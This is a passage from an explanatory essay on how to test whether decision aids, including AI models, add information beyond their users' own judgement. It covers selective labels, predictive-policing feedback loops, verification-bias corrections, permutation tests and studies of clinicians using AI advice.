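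The GT200 may have been worse than no safeguard, though Bangkok Post's *Government bombs out* reports that the army argued the opposite. According to the Working Group, three border police officers died in 2008 while investigating an object on which the device had given a negative reading.

A reading could also produce a confession that seemed to confirm it. *Were the GT200 devices of any use?*, a blog post by BP, suggests that a suspect who believed in the device might confess when it pointed at him. Human Rights Watch found that soldiers treated readings as grounds for detention under an emergency decree, which allowed them to hold people for 30 days without effective court oversight. It also found that many of the people they detained this way were tortured. A confession obtained under those conditions results from the reading, so it can't count as evidence that the reading was right.

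Field records can mislead even when the detector works. The US Supreme Court made this point about a drug-detection dog in *Florida v. Harris* (2013), excerpted by the Indiana Office of Court Services. Officers rarely search a car that the dog has ignored, so its misses usually go unnoticed. The records may also overstate its false alarms, because a dog that alerts to a car with no drugs in it may have smelled drugs that were there earlier. The Court therefore preferred controlled tests, whose designers know where the drugs are. The handler must not know, or he may cue the dog.

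### When the user's judgement becomes the outcome

Developers often lack an independent outcome and use an expert's opinion instead. For example, they might score a model that reads X-rays against the radiologist's report. In the earlier example, the user is right 80% of the time, aid 1 copies her, and aid 2 is right 70% of the time with independent errors. Scored against the user's own answers, aid 1 is 100% accurate and aid 2 only 62%. The test marks aid 2 wrong on all 140 questions where it would have corrected her. No later calculation can recover the added information, because P(Y | H) is already 0 or 1 when Y is the same as H.

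Acting on an aid's output can also change the outcome. If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics in time, the patient may never meet the criteria for sepsis, and the alert is recorded as a false alarm. The aid therefore looks worse when doctors respond well to it. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), which examines how recorded outcomes mislead developers, calls this an intervention effect. An evaluator can avoid the effect by running the aid for a few months without showing anyone its output, but patients get no benefit from it during that time.

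### Outcomes that a decision hides

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial wants to know whether he would miss his court date or commit another crime, but if she keeps him in jail, nobody finds out. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the data contain outcomes, or labels, only for people who received a certain decision. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such data estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the risk among people with recorded characteristics X for whom the human made the decision that lets the outcome be observed (D = 1). It doesn't estimate P(Y | X), the risk among all people with those characteristics.

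Suppose 200 defendants look identical on paper. The judge releases 100, and ten of them miss their court date. She detains the other 100 because of something she noticed in the courtroom, and 40 of them would have missed theirs. The group's risk is 25%, but a model trained on the released defendants would estimate it at 10%. An evaluator who trusted the model would conclude that the judge had jailed 100 low-risk people for no reason. What she noticed did help predict who would miss court, but because she detained those defendants, no one could observe whether they would have.

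The same gap affects other services. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that when a child-protection hotline decides not to investigate a report, nobody learns what an investigation would have found. Banks never see whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

A randomised trial doesn't remove the problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a trial of a bail risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin, reports that a judge went against the score's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, and that the recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions. The researchers could see what happened when the judge released someone without the cash bail the score had recommended, but when the judge required cash bail against the score's recommendation, they couldn't see how the person would have behaved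 without it.

One partial remedy relies on differences between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases roughly at random. A strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants, and nine of them miss their court date. A lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them miss theirs. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, plus 30 more, those 30 account for the nine extra failures, a rate of 30%. The method fails if the judges differ in whom they consider dangerous as well as in how strict they are. It also reveals nothing about the ten defendants whom both would detain.

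*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes another approach, which fills in a missing outcome as negative when several decision-makers consistently reject the same kind of case. This may be reasonable for training a model, but it is circular as a test of whether an aid adds information, because it assumes the users were right wherever they agreed.

### Crime records that follow the patrols

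Police departments use software to predict where crime will occur, and officers then find crime in the places it sends them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with two neighbourhoods and one officer. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by neighbourhood. Each day, the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood, and puts the ball back. If he finds a crime there, the department adds another ball of that colour. It adds no balls for the neighbourhood he didn't visit.

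If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the split of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the starting records, so the department never learns that the rates are equal. If a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one neighbourhood and 11% of the time in the other, all patrols eventually go to the second. But if each neighbourhood starts with 100 recorded crimes, the second accounts for 90% of the records in the model only after trillions of crimes. This shift is much faster when the rates differ more or when the software discards old data.

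Ensign and colleagues therefore also ran simulations with data from Oakland, California, which Lum and Isaac had assembled for an earlier study of drug policing. The police had recorded 609 incidents in the busiest area, 379 in the second busiest and seven in a third area chosen at random. Estimated drug use in the three areas, based largely on public health surveys, was 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. The busiest area had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the third, but only 1.6 times as much estimated drug use.

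On those estimates, the busiest area should get 56.7% of patrols when paired with the second-busiest. In simulations of 1,000 days, with old records gradually dropping out, its share rose to 100%. Counting residents' reports equally with the crimes police discovered brought its share closer to the right one but did not correct it. In year-long simulations of PredPol, a commercial program, the predictions fluctuated widely between runs and did not settle at the right ratio.

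The simulations assume that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, so they isolate the effect of feedback but can't show how strong it is in a real city. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) also found that feedback concentrated patrols in its simulations of Baltimore. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate there than sending officers to past hotspots, but it amplified bias faster in most scenarios. Black neighbourhoods received more police on average in most simulations, though this varied with the type of crime and the algorithm.

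If all patrols go to the neighbourhood the software predicts, every crime they discover will be there, and the prediction will appear perfect whether or not it is right. Crimes that residents report are a better standard because they don't require a patrol to be present. But people in some areas are less likely to report crimes, so evaluators may also need to survey victims.

### Checking cases the aid did not flag

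The most direct remedy for verification bias is to check a random sample of the unflagged cases. The evaluator can then correct for the fact that officers or doctors check some groups more often than others:

corrected sensitivity = (a / p₁) / (a / p₁ + c / p₀)

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the aid flags. Here a is the number of true cases found among the flagged cases that were checked, and c is the number found among the unflagged cases that were checked. p₁ and p₀ are the shares of flagged and unflagged cases checked. At the checkpoint with the useless device, officers might search all 200 cars with an alarm and a random 80 of the other 800. They would find contraband in 20 of the cars with an alarm and about 8 of the others. Because they searched only one in ten of the cars without an alarm, each of those 8 stands for ten cars. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 20/(20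 + 80), or 20%, instead of the apparent 100%. With so few finds the estimate is rough, and the data would be compatible with anything from about an eighth to a third.

Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling for binary diagnostic*, tests, apply several such corrections to an old study of diaphanography, which looks for breast cancer by shining light through the breast. Only 88 of its 900 patients had a biopsy:

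| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67 | 37 | 26 | 47 |
| Negative | 833 | 51 | 7 | 114 |

Counting only the biopsied patients, the scan caught 26 of 33 cancers, or 79%. After correction, it caught 47 of 161, or 29%.

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, doctors chose whom to biopsy without regard to anything else that predicts cancer. This is unlikely, because a doctor who orders a biopsy after a negative scan has probably felt a lump. If so, the other 782 patients with negative scans were less likely to have cancer than the 51 who had biopsies, and the corrected sensitivity of 29% is too low. If none of the 782 had cancer, the sensitivity would be about 87%. Without any assumption about the patients who had no biopsy, the sensitivity could be between 3% and 89%.

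The evaluator can narrow this range by recording why doctors check some patients and not others. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes a version of the correction that also uses imaging and clinical information. For a decision aid, this information must include the user's prior view, so p₁ and p₀ need separate values for each level of suspicion. But *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when decision-makers act on information missing from the data, an evaluator may be able to calculate only a range. Calculating a single figure also requires that every kind of case had some chance of being checked.

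A random sample meets both conditions because the evaluator sets the chance that a case is checked. Ensign and colleagues' remedy for policing uses the same principle. If police go to one area 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the department drops from its data 90% of the crimes they discover in the first area and 10% of those they discover in the second. In their simulations, this brought the patrols close to the right split.

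Random checks take time and can burden the people checked. Unsuspected drivers have to wait while officers search their cars, and a hospital can't order biopsies for healthy patients just to test a scanner. Evaluators sometimes use a less invasive check for unflagged cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 57 of 131 patients with normal or near-normal scans had an angiogram, the reference test. For the other 74, the researchers watched for later signs of a clot. This spares patients an invasive test, but if the scan misses a small clot that dissolves by itself, the result counts as a correct negative, which makes the scan look more accurate than it is.

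### Outside judges and planted cases

When no single test can establish the diagnosis, outside specialists can decide what was wrong with each patient. They should see evidence that arrived later, such as culture results and how the illness developed, but not the aid's output, the doctor's diagnosis or the treatments she ordered based on what she suspected. Two specialists can classify each case separately, and a third can settle disagreements. At 20 minutes a record, the first two would need about 330 hours between them for 500 patients.

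Hiding the doctor's opinion from the specialists doesn't make them fully independent of her. If they rely on the same early signs and share her training, they will repeat some of her mistakes. The aid will then get no credit for some cases in which it was right and she was wrong. The later evidence gives the specialists a basis for their verdict that she didn't have.

Planted cases, such as the Houston laboratory's invented ones, avoid this difficulty because the evaluator knows the answer before the test starts. At a checkpoint, the evaluator could mix 50 cars with hidden packages and 50 empty ones into the ordinary traffic. If the drivers don't know which cars are loaded, any success must come from the device. To test how operator and device perform together, the evaluator would need drivers who know which cars are loaded.

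Planted cases measure performance only on the cases somebody thought to invent. A hospital can plant a textbook case of sepsis in a test queue far more easily than a confusing one, but an aid may add the most information on confusing cases.

### When no outcome will ever be known

Sometimes none of these methods can establish the truth. Nobody will ever know how a particular detained defendant would have behaved if released, or whether a policy that a government rejected would have worked. For a question such as whether a grant "relates to DEI", outside judges can apply a written definition, and the evaluator can compare the aid's answers with theirs.

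Even without knowing any outcomes, an evaluator can prove that an aid adds nothing. If the aid's output depends only on the user's prior view, P(Y | H, A) equals P(Y | H) whatever Y turns out to be. The two-by-two test can reveal such an aid. Proving that an aid does add information requires outcomes, because an aid whose answers follow the evidence may be using it well or badly.

To reach a positive finding, the evaluator has to look at similar cases whose outcomes are known, such as defendants released by a lenient judge or policies that another country tried. How far the result carries over is a matter of judgement, but the evaluator can state how wrong it could be by recalculating it under the best and worst assumptions about the missing outcomes, as with the 3% and 89% for the breast scan. If the aid seems to add information under only one of these assumptions, the data can't justify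 relying on it for those decisions.

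## Calculating how much the aid adds to the user's own judgement

Once the outcomes are known, the evaluator has a table with one row per case and three columns: the user's view before she saw the aid (H), the aid's output (A) and the true outcome (Y). If the software locked H before showing A, and Y came from an independent source, the evaluator needs no other data. The evaluator can first test whether A still predicts Y among cases with the same H. Because an aid can pass this test and still be worth nothing to someone making a decision, the evaluator can then calculate what the extra prediction is worth to that person.

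### A test for any added information

Suppose a doctor rated two patients "probably septic", and the aid answered yes for one and no for the other. If the aid's output carries no information beyond the doctor's view, it doesn't matter which patient got which answer, so exchanging the two answers should do no harm on average. A permutation test applies this idea to many pairs:

1. Pair up cases in which the user's view was the same.
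2. Count how many outcomes the aid predicted correctly.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the aid's two outputs and leave everything else as it was.
4. Count the correct predictions again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a thousand times or more, starting from the original data each time.

If the aid adds nothing, the real arrangement is just one of many equally likely ones, so its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the shuffled scores. If only 1% of the shuffles score at least as well as the real arrangement, either the aid adds information or the real arrangement got a score that high by luck, which would happen about one time in a hundred.

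A swap changes the score only when the two patients had different outcomes and the aid gave them different answers. In the earlier example, the user is right 80% of the time and the aid 70%, with independent errors. Among 500 pairs, a swap would turn two right answers into two wrong ones in about 78 pairs and two wrong answers into two right ones in about 14. Coin tosses would produce a split that uneven less than once in a billion tests. An aid that copies the user always gives both patients in a pair the same answer, so no swap changes the score and the aid can't pass the test.

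Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, designed the test for the opposite purpose, to find out whether human experts add anything to an algorithm. They paired cases with identical inputs to the algorithm and swapped the experts' decisions. They tried the test on 3,617 people who came to three emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which adds up points for nine facts such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. A decision to admit counted as correct if the patient later needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

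The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% had one of these outcomes, and 55% of their decisions were correct. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and missed almost as few serious cases. Alur and colleagues then formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair would have made them worse in 42 pairs and better in only two, and fewer than one in a thousand shuffles did as well as the real decisions. The doctors must have been using something the score leaves out, perhaps whether the patient was taking blood thinners, though a hospital that compared only accuracy might have concluded that they contributed nothing.

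One weakness of the result is that admission itself may have made a recorded bad outcome more likely, because a patient can have an urgent procedure in hospital only after being admitted. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist decides on the procedure, and that counting readmissions catches patients who should not have gone home. Both points reduce the problem but probably don't remove it.

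The problem is worse when the decision is meant to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to advisers at Georgia State University, who worked with software that flags students at risk of dropping out. Five of the 20 listed kinds of help from advisers were related to students' later results, even after allowing for the data available to an algorithm. But a student may do well because the adviser chose the right student to help, or because the help would have worked for anyone. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of what happened can't separate these explanations. The same is true of an AI aid whose output triggers treatment.

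Reversing the test creates a problem when doctors record their own judgement, H, as a percentage. Few cases match exactly, so the evaluator may pair a patient rated 62% with one rated 68%. An aid that copies the doctor would also give 62% and 68%. Because the patient rated 68% is more likely to be ill, swapping the outputs makes the predictions worse, and the copy passes the test even though it adds nothing. Grouping both ratings as "60 to 70%" doesn't help, because the aid's outputs still contain the difference between them. The evaluator can check for this problem by running the test with H in place of the aid's output. If H passes, the matching is too loose.

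### Putting a value on the addition

The permutation test can show that an aid adds something, but not whether the addition would change a decision. For that, Guo and colleagues compare the best results a person could achieve with and without the aid. They define

R(V) = E[max over d of E(S(d, Y) | V)]

Here V is what the person knows, d is a possible decision, and S is the payoff from that decision when the outcome is Y. R(V) is the average payoff for someone who always makes the best decision that V allows. The aid's complementary information value is R(H, A) − R(H).

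Suppose again that the user is right 80% of the time and the aid is right 70% of the time. A wrong decision has a payoff of −10 and a right one has a payoff of 0. The user can also refer any case to a specialist who is always right, for a payoff of −3.

| What the user knows | Share of cases | Chance she is wrong | Cost of deciding herself | Cost of referring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
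| Only her own view | 100% | 20% | 2.00 | 3.00 | Decide |
| The aid agrees with her | 62% | 9.7% | 0.97 | 3.00 | Decide |
| The aid disagrees | 38% | 36.8% | 3.68 | 3.00 | Refer |

Without the aid, she should decide every case herself, at an average cost of 2.00. With it, she should refer the cases where its answer differs from hers, which lowers the average cost to 0.62 × 0.97 + 0.38 × 3.00, or 1.74. The aid is therefore worth 0.26 a case. An aid that only copied her answers would never differ from them, so the average cost would stay at 2.00 and the aid would be worth 0.

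The aid's value of 0.26 also depends on the user's options. If a referral costs 2, the same aid is worth 0.64. If a referral costs 4, or if there is no specialist, the aid is worth nothing as long as both kinds of error cost the same, because she should keep her own answer even when the aid's answer differs. If missing a disease costs 15 and a false alarm costs 5, she should switch from no to yes whenever the aid's answer is yes, because even a 37% chance of disease is high enough to justify answering yes. The aid is then worth 0.45 a case without any referrals.

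An evaluator who doesn't know the costs can measure the information itself. Amin and colleagues show that if the payoff is a logarithmic score for stated probabilities, the value of a source equals its mutual information with the outcome. In the example, the user's view supplies 0.28 bits per case, where one bit would fully settle a yes-or-no question. The aid supplies 0.12 bits on its own but adds only 0.08 to the user's view. These figures are the same whether or not a specialist is available, so a hospital can't use them to decide whether to buy the aid.

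An output that is useless alone can also be decisive when combined with the user's judgement. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two random bits and an outcome that depends on whether they differ. Neither bit alone provides any information about the outcome, but together they determine it. A warning light that comes on exactly when the user has made a mistake would work this way. Someone who saw only the light would learn nothing about whether the patient was ill, but the user could correct every error. Scoring the aid on its own accuracy would not detect this value, nor would a permutation test that treats the light being on as a prediction of illness. The evaluator has to work out what the output implies separately for each value of H.

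With real data, nobody knows the true probabilities, so Guo and colleagues estimate them. They fit one statistical model that predicts Y from H and another that predicts Y from H and A, use each model's predictions to choose the best decision for every case, and compare the payoffs. They warn that the evaluator must test the models on cases not used to fit them, and check that events given a probability of 30% occur about 30% of the time.

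Without fresh cases, even a coin can appear valuable. Suppose the aid tosses a coin in each of 40 cases and agrees with the user in 20 of them. The user may happen to be wrong in seven or more of the 20 disagreements, and referring the disagreements will then appear to save money. The same can happen with the agreements. The coin will appear to have some value in about 16% of such evaluations. Its calculated value will never be negative, because the calculation always includes the option of ignoring the aid.

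### X-rays, fake videos and house prices

Guo and colleagues applied the calculation to chest X-rays from a public hospital database. They used the radiologists' written reports as H and the predictions of five image-recognition models as A. They took the outcome from two blood tests that can reveal heart trouble, so it did not depend on the reports or the predictions. Each model added information to the reports, and vice versa. The differences between the models were small.

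This is good evidence that the models found something in the images that the reports did not contain, but weaker evidence that the radiologists had missed it. Radiologists write reports to answer the treating doctor's question, and nobody had asked them to predict the blood tests. If a radiologist noticed a slightly enlarged heart but didn't think it was worth mentioning, a model that detected it would get credit for adding information.

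The researchers also used data from an online experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes, first alone and then with the prediction of a model that was right about 65% of the time. They measured the information in each set of judgements as a share of the most anyone could have learned from all the available information. The people's own judgements contained about 15%, the model's predictions about 65%, and the answers people gave after seeing the predictions only about 30%. The complementary information value is therefore an upper limit on what users gain from the aid, and they may gain much less.

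In the house-price experiment described earlier, the calculation correctly identified the more helpful of two equally accurate models. The calculated value was 4.61 percentage points of error for the model with the disguised features and 2.00 for the other. The real gap between the two groups of participants was much smaller, except when the display highlighted what the model could add. Both groups also improved by about six points, which was more than the calculated values. One likely reason is that R(H) is calculated as if the original guesses were put to the best possible use, including a correction for people who always guess too low. The participants had made no such correction, so some of their improvement probably came from fixing errors that could have been fixed using their original guesses alone.

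### Counting the same evidence twice

An aid whose calculated value is zero can still do harm in use. Suppose the user who is right 80% of the time is 95% sure in half of her cases and 65% sure in the other half, and both confidence levels are accurate. She should refer the less certain half, because deciding those cases herself would cost an average of 3.50 each and a referral costs 3.00. This lowers her average cost to 1.75 per case without any aid.

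Suppose an aid simply repeats her view and her level of confidence, but she takes it for an independent source. On an uncertain case, she then combines two opinions that each seem 65% reliable and becomes 78% sure. Her expected loss from keeping the case now seems to be only 2.25, so she keeps it. She is still wrong on 35% of these cases, and her overall average loss goes back up to 2.00 because she no longer recognizes when she is unsure.

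Most aids are neither pure echoes nor fully independent. Amin and colleagues model what lies between. The user and the aid each average a number of equally good clues about some quantity, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the aid's clues that the user already has. A user who ignores the overlap weights the aid's estimate as if all its clues were new. Suppose she has 100 clues, general background knowledge is worth another 100, and the aid has 40. On a scale where her average squared error without the aid is 0.500, their formulas give:

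| Aid's clues she already has | Error if she allows for the overlap | Error if she ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| 16 of 40 | 0.464 | 0.472 |
| 28 of 40 | 0.489 | 0.514 |
| 40 of 40 | 0.500 | 0.556 |

With 28 shared clues, the aid contains useful information but still makes her judgement worse. In this model, an aid always helps if she already has fewer than half of its clues. If she has more than half, a weak aid does harm, and the more the clues overlap, the stronger the aid must be to help. The exact cut-off depends on the model's assumptions, and real evidence doesn't come in equal clues. But even without those assumptions, extra information can't hurt someone who uses it correctly, so if the aid makes her judgement worse, she is misusing it.

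In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Some radiologists judged the same patient under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, which showed how each person's estimate changed. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The predictions helped when the AI was very confident or the radiologist was unsure, but made diagnoses worse when the AI was uncertain or the radiologist was confident.

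The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's, so they had not ignored it. To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model in which a radiologist's final log-odds are a weighted sum of her own evidence and the AI's. In the version that fitted best, the radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading, and they treated the two as independent although both came from the same X-ray. The researchers show that the first mistake alone would only have made the AI less helpful, but the second can make a diagnosis worse than it would have been without the AI.

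The clinical history, which the AI never saw, did improve the radiologists' diagnoses. Part of that gain may come from how the researchers defined a correct answer. They used the average opinion of five specialists who had also read the history, so radiologists who read it would tend to agree with them more. The harm from the AI's predictions is harder to explain this way.

### When a model of the user beats the user

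An aid that only reflects the user's own thinking can improve on the user's judgement. Since the 1960s, psychologists have built formulas using only an expert's past judgements, and these formulas often predict outcomes better than the expert does. They call this method judgmental bootstrapping. It goes back at least to 1923, when Henry Wallace, later the US vice-president, suggested using a formula to analyse how judges rated corn.

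Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients. Each psychologist had rated the same 861 patients from 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg built a formula for each psychologist by finding the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced their ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the formulas' predictions. Of the 29 formulas, 86% were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. When Goldberg built the formulas from only a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

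The usual explanation is that people apply their own rules inconsistently. A psychologist who is tired or bored, or who has just seen a striking case, may rate a patient differently than she would have the day before. The formula gives the same answer every time. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020) likewise attributes the improvement to greater reliability. Goldberg's data support this. When he averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, most of the random variation cancelled out, and the correlation rose to 0.35. A formula built from the averaged ratings reached only 0.33, presumably because there was little inconsistency left to remove.

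Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, describe an equation that separates the parts of a judge's performance:

r = G × Rₛ × Rₑ + C × √(1 − Rₛ²) × √(1 − Rₑ²)

The judge's correlation with the outcome is r. Rₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the outcome, Rₛ is how closely a weighted sum reproduces the judge's ratings, and G is how well those two sums agree. C covers anything the judge picks up that no weighted sum can express. The formula that imitates the judge has a correlation of G × Rₑ with the outcome, which for Goldberg's typical psychologist is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Her own correlation is lower because her inconsistency (an Rₛ of 0.77) subtracts about 0.07, while her feel for more complicated patterns adds only about 0.05.

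Kaufmann and Wittmann reviewed 35 studies and found that models of the judge did better overall than the judges themselves, with no clear difference between experts and novices. The results varied widely, from a gain of 0.17 over students who predicted other students' grades to a loss of about the same size against clinicians who estimated IQ from inkblot tests. Technical choices also affect the comparison. In a study of 43 bank loan officers who predicted bankruptcies, most officers beat their models, but when Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios, 72% of the models beat the officers.

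It is tempting to think that such a formula distils the expert's wisdom. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested this in 1979 with formulas whose weights he and a colleague had drawn at random. They fixed only the direction of each weight, so that better test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favour. These are the correlations with the true outcomes in five studies:

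| Task | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Artificial values given to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

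Random weights roughly matched or beat the judge's own weights in four of the five studies, and equal weights beat the judge's in all five. The judges' expertise lay mostly in knowing which facts mattered and in which direction. An aid that improves on its users in a similar task may therefore only be adding up the right facts the same way every time, which a spreadsheet could do.

### Telling consistency from new information

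These formulas make it harder to say what counts as ratification. Suppose a doctor's usual approach would be right 87.5% of the time, but in one case in ten she slips and gives the opposite answer, so she is right 80% of the time overall. A formula that follows her usual approach would lower her average loss from 2.00 to 1.25. It is therefore worth 0.75 a case, almost three times as much as the aid with independent errors. It also passes the permutation test, because it shows which of her answers were slips. By the definition used so far, the formula adds information, even though it contains no evidence she lacked and no medical knowledge except her own.

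The example is generous to the formula, since a real one would lose some of what she notices. But a hospital should still find out whether its aid works this way, because there are cheaper ways to get the same benefit. The evaluator can build a model of the judge, M, from the locked records of H and the facts of each case, without using any outcomes. Comparing three values then divides the aid's contribution:

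- **R(H, M) − R(H)** is the gain from consistency.
- **R(H, M, A) − R(H, M)** is what the aid adds once the user is consistent.

For the doctor who slips, the first difference is 0.75. The aid that was previously worth 0.26 to her now adds nothing at these costs. Its output still contains information, but no longer enough to change a decision, because when it disagrees with the formula, the formula is still right 75% of the time. Following the formula then has an expected cost of 2.50, less than the 3.00 for a referral.

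The evaluator should repeat the comparison with an equal-weight formula in place of M, since Dawes found that such formulas often do better. In another check, which needs no formula, the doctor judges some cases twice, weeks apart and without knowing which are repeats, and the evaluator uses the average of her two judgements as H. If the aid's value shrinks a lot, much of it came from correcting her inconsistency. Averaging two judgements removes only part of that inconsistency, so a small remaining value could also come from correcting it.

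An aid can add more than consistency without using new evidence. Goldberg also tested a formula derived from actual diagnoses, which added three questionnaire scores and subtracted two others. Its correlation with the diagnoses was 0.44, compared with 0.31 for the typical model of a psychologist. Both used the same questionnaire, but the better formula was based on how the scores relate to the diagnosis, which the psychologists didn't know or didn't apply. A model of the judge can't add that knowledge, because it reproduces her mistaken beliefs along with her sound ones.

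### How many cases the evaluator needs

Showing that an aid adds something takes fewer cases than measuring what it is worth. Suppose the user is right 80% of the time, the aid's errors are independent of hers, and the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of passing a useless aid. To have an 80% chance of detecting the added information with the permutation test, the evaluator needs roughly this many cases:

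| Aid's accuracy | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 150 |
| 60% | 500 |
| 55% | 2,000 |

If the errors overlap, as they usually do, the numbers will be higher. In Alur and colleagues' data, with only 100 pairs of patients, swapping the doctors' decisions made the decisions worse in five pairs and better in one, which was not quite enough to rule out luck.

With 1,000 cases, the value estimated at 0.26 in the worked example could lie anywhere between about 0.07 and 0.45. A hospital could conclude that the aid was worth something, but perhaps not that it was worth its price. Building a model of the judge also takes data. Dawes recommends 15 to 20 cases for each fact in the formula before trusting fitted weights over equal ones, so a formula with ten facts needs 150 to 200 cases.

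### Coarse records and different users

Collecting more cases will not make up for a poor record of the user's view. If the software records only a yes or no from the doctor who is 95% sure in half of her cases and 65% sure in the other half, an aid that merely repeats her confidence will appear to add 0.25 a case, nearly the same as the 0.26 for the aid with independent errors. The calculated value would have been 0 if the software had recorded her confidence.

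Asking for a probability fixes this example but not every case, because people can record details whose importance they don't see. Dawes cites a study by Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors coded features of each sample and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features they had coded did predict survival. An aid that used those codes to produce a better severity rating would have added a lot of information beyond the doctors' ratings, but none beyond the features they coded. Whether that counts as new information depends on which of the two the evaluator records as H. The safest course is to record both and report the aid's value over each.

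The value also belongs to a particular group of users. With the same aid and the same costs as before, and independent errors throughout, it changes like this:

| User's accuracy | Average cost alone | Average cost with the aid | Value of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 3.00 | 2.37 | 0.63 |
| 80% | 2.00 | 1.74 | 0.26 |
| 92% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The least accurate user should refer every case if she has no aid, but with the aid she can keep the cases where it agrees with her. The most accurate user should ignore the aid, because she is right 83% of the time even when it disagrees with her. An evaluator who pooled the first and last groups would report a value of about 0.3, which is not the correct value for any user in the study.

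Pooling cases can also make an aid appear to add information when it adds none. Suppose patients in intensive care are sicker than those on an ordinary ward, and the aid flags them more often. Among all patients whom doctors rated "possibly septic", those the aid flags will then have sepsis more often, even if its flags depend only on the ward, which the doctors already know. The evaluator should therefore pair cases from the same ward and, where there are enough of them, from the same doctor.

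## Testing whether the aid improves decisions or only raises confidence

The value calculated from locked records is only an upper limit, so the evaluator still has to test what real users gain from the aid. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a gap that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it, so it evidently could have helped doctors more than it did.

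One possible reason is that people accept advice that suits them and find reasons to reject the rest. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* analyses transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded middling risk scores. When a score differed from their own decision, they explained that the algorithm put too much weight on the family's history and didn't know the context. Both objections may be correct, but if the caseworkers raise them only against scores they disagree with, even an informative score will only ratify their decisions.

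### Advice that fits what the user expects

Researchers use the term "selective adherence" for following advice more readily because it fits a stereotype. It can make a neutral aid produce unequal results. Suppose an aid warns about 20 of every 100 benefit claimants in each of two groups and is equally accurate for both. If officials act on 16 of the warnings about one group and eight of those about the other, claimants in the first group are twice as likely to lose their benefits.

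In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm or when it matches a stereotype. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the experiment found no automation bias. A second experiment repeated that result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. A third experiment, with civil servants, did not find this selective adherence. The researchers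 suggest that a recent Dutch scandal over discriminatory benefit checks had made the civil servants more careful, which is plausible but untested.

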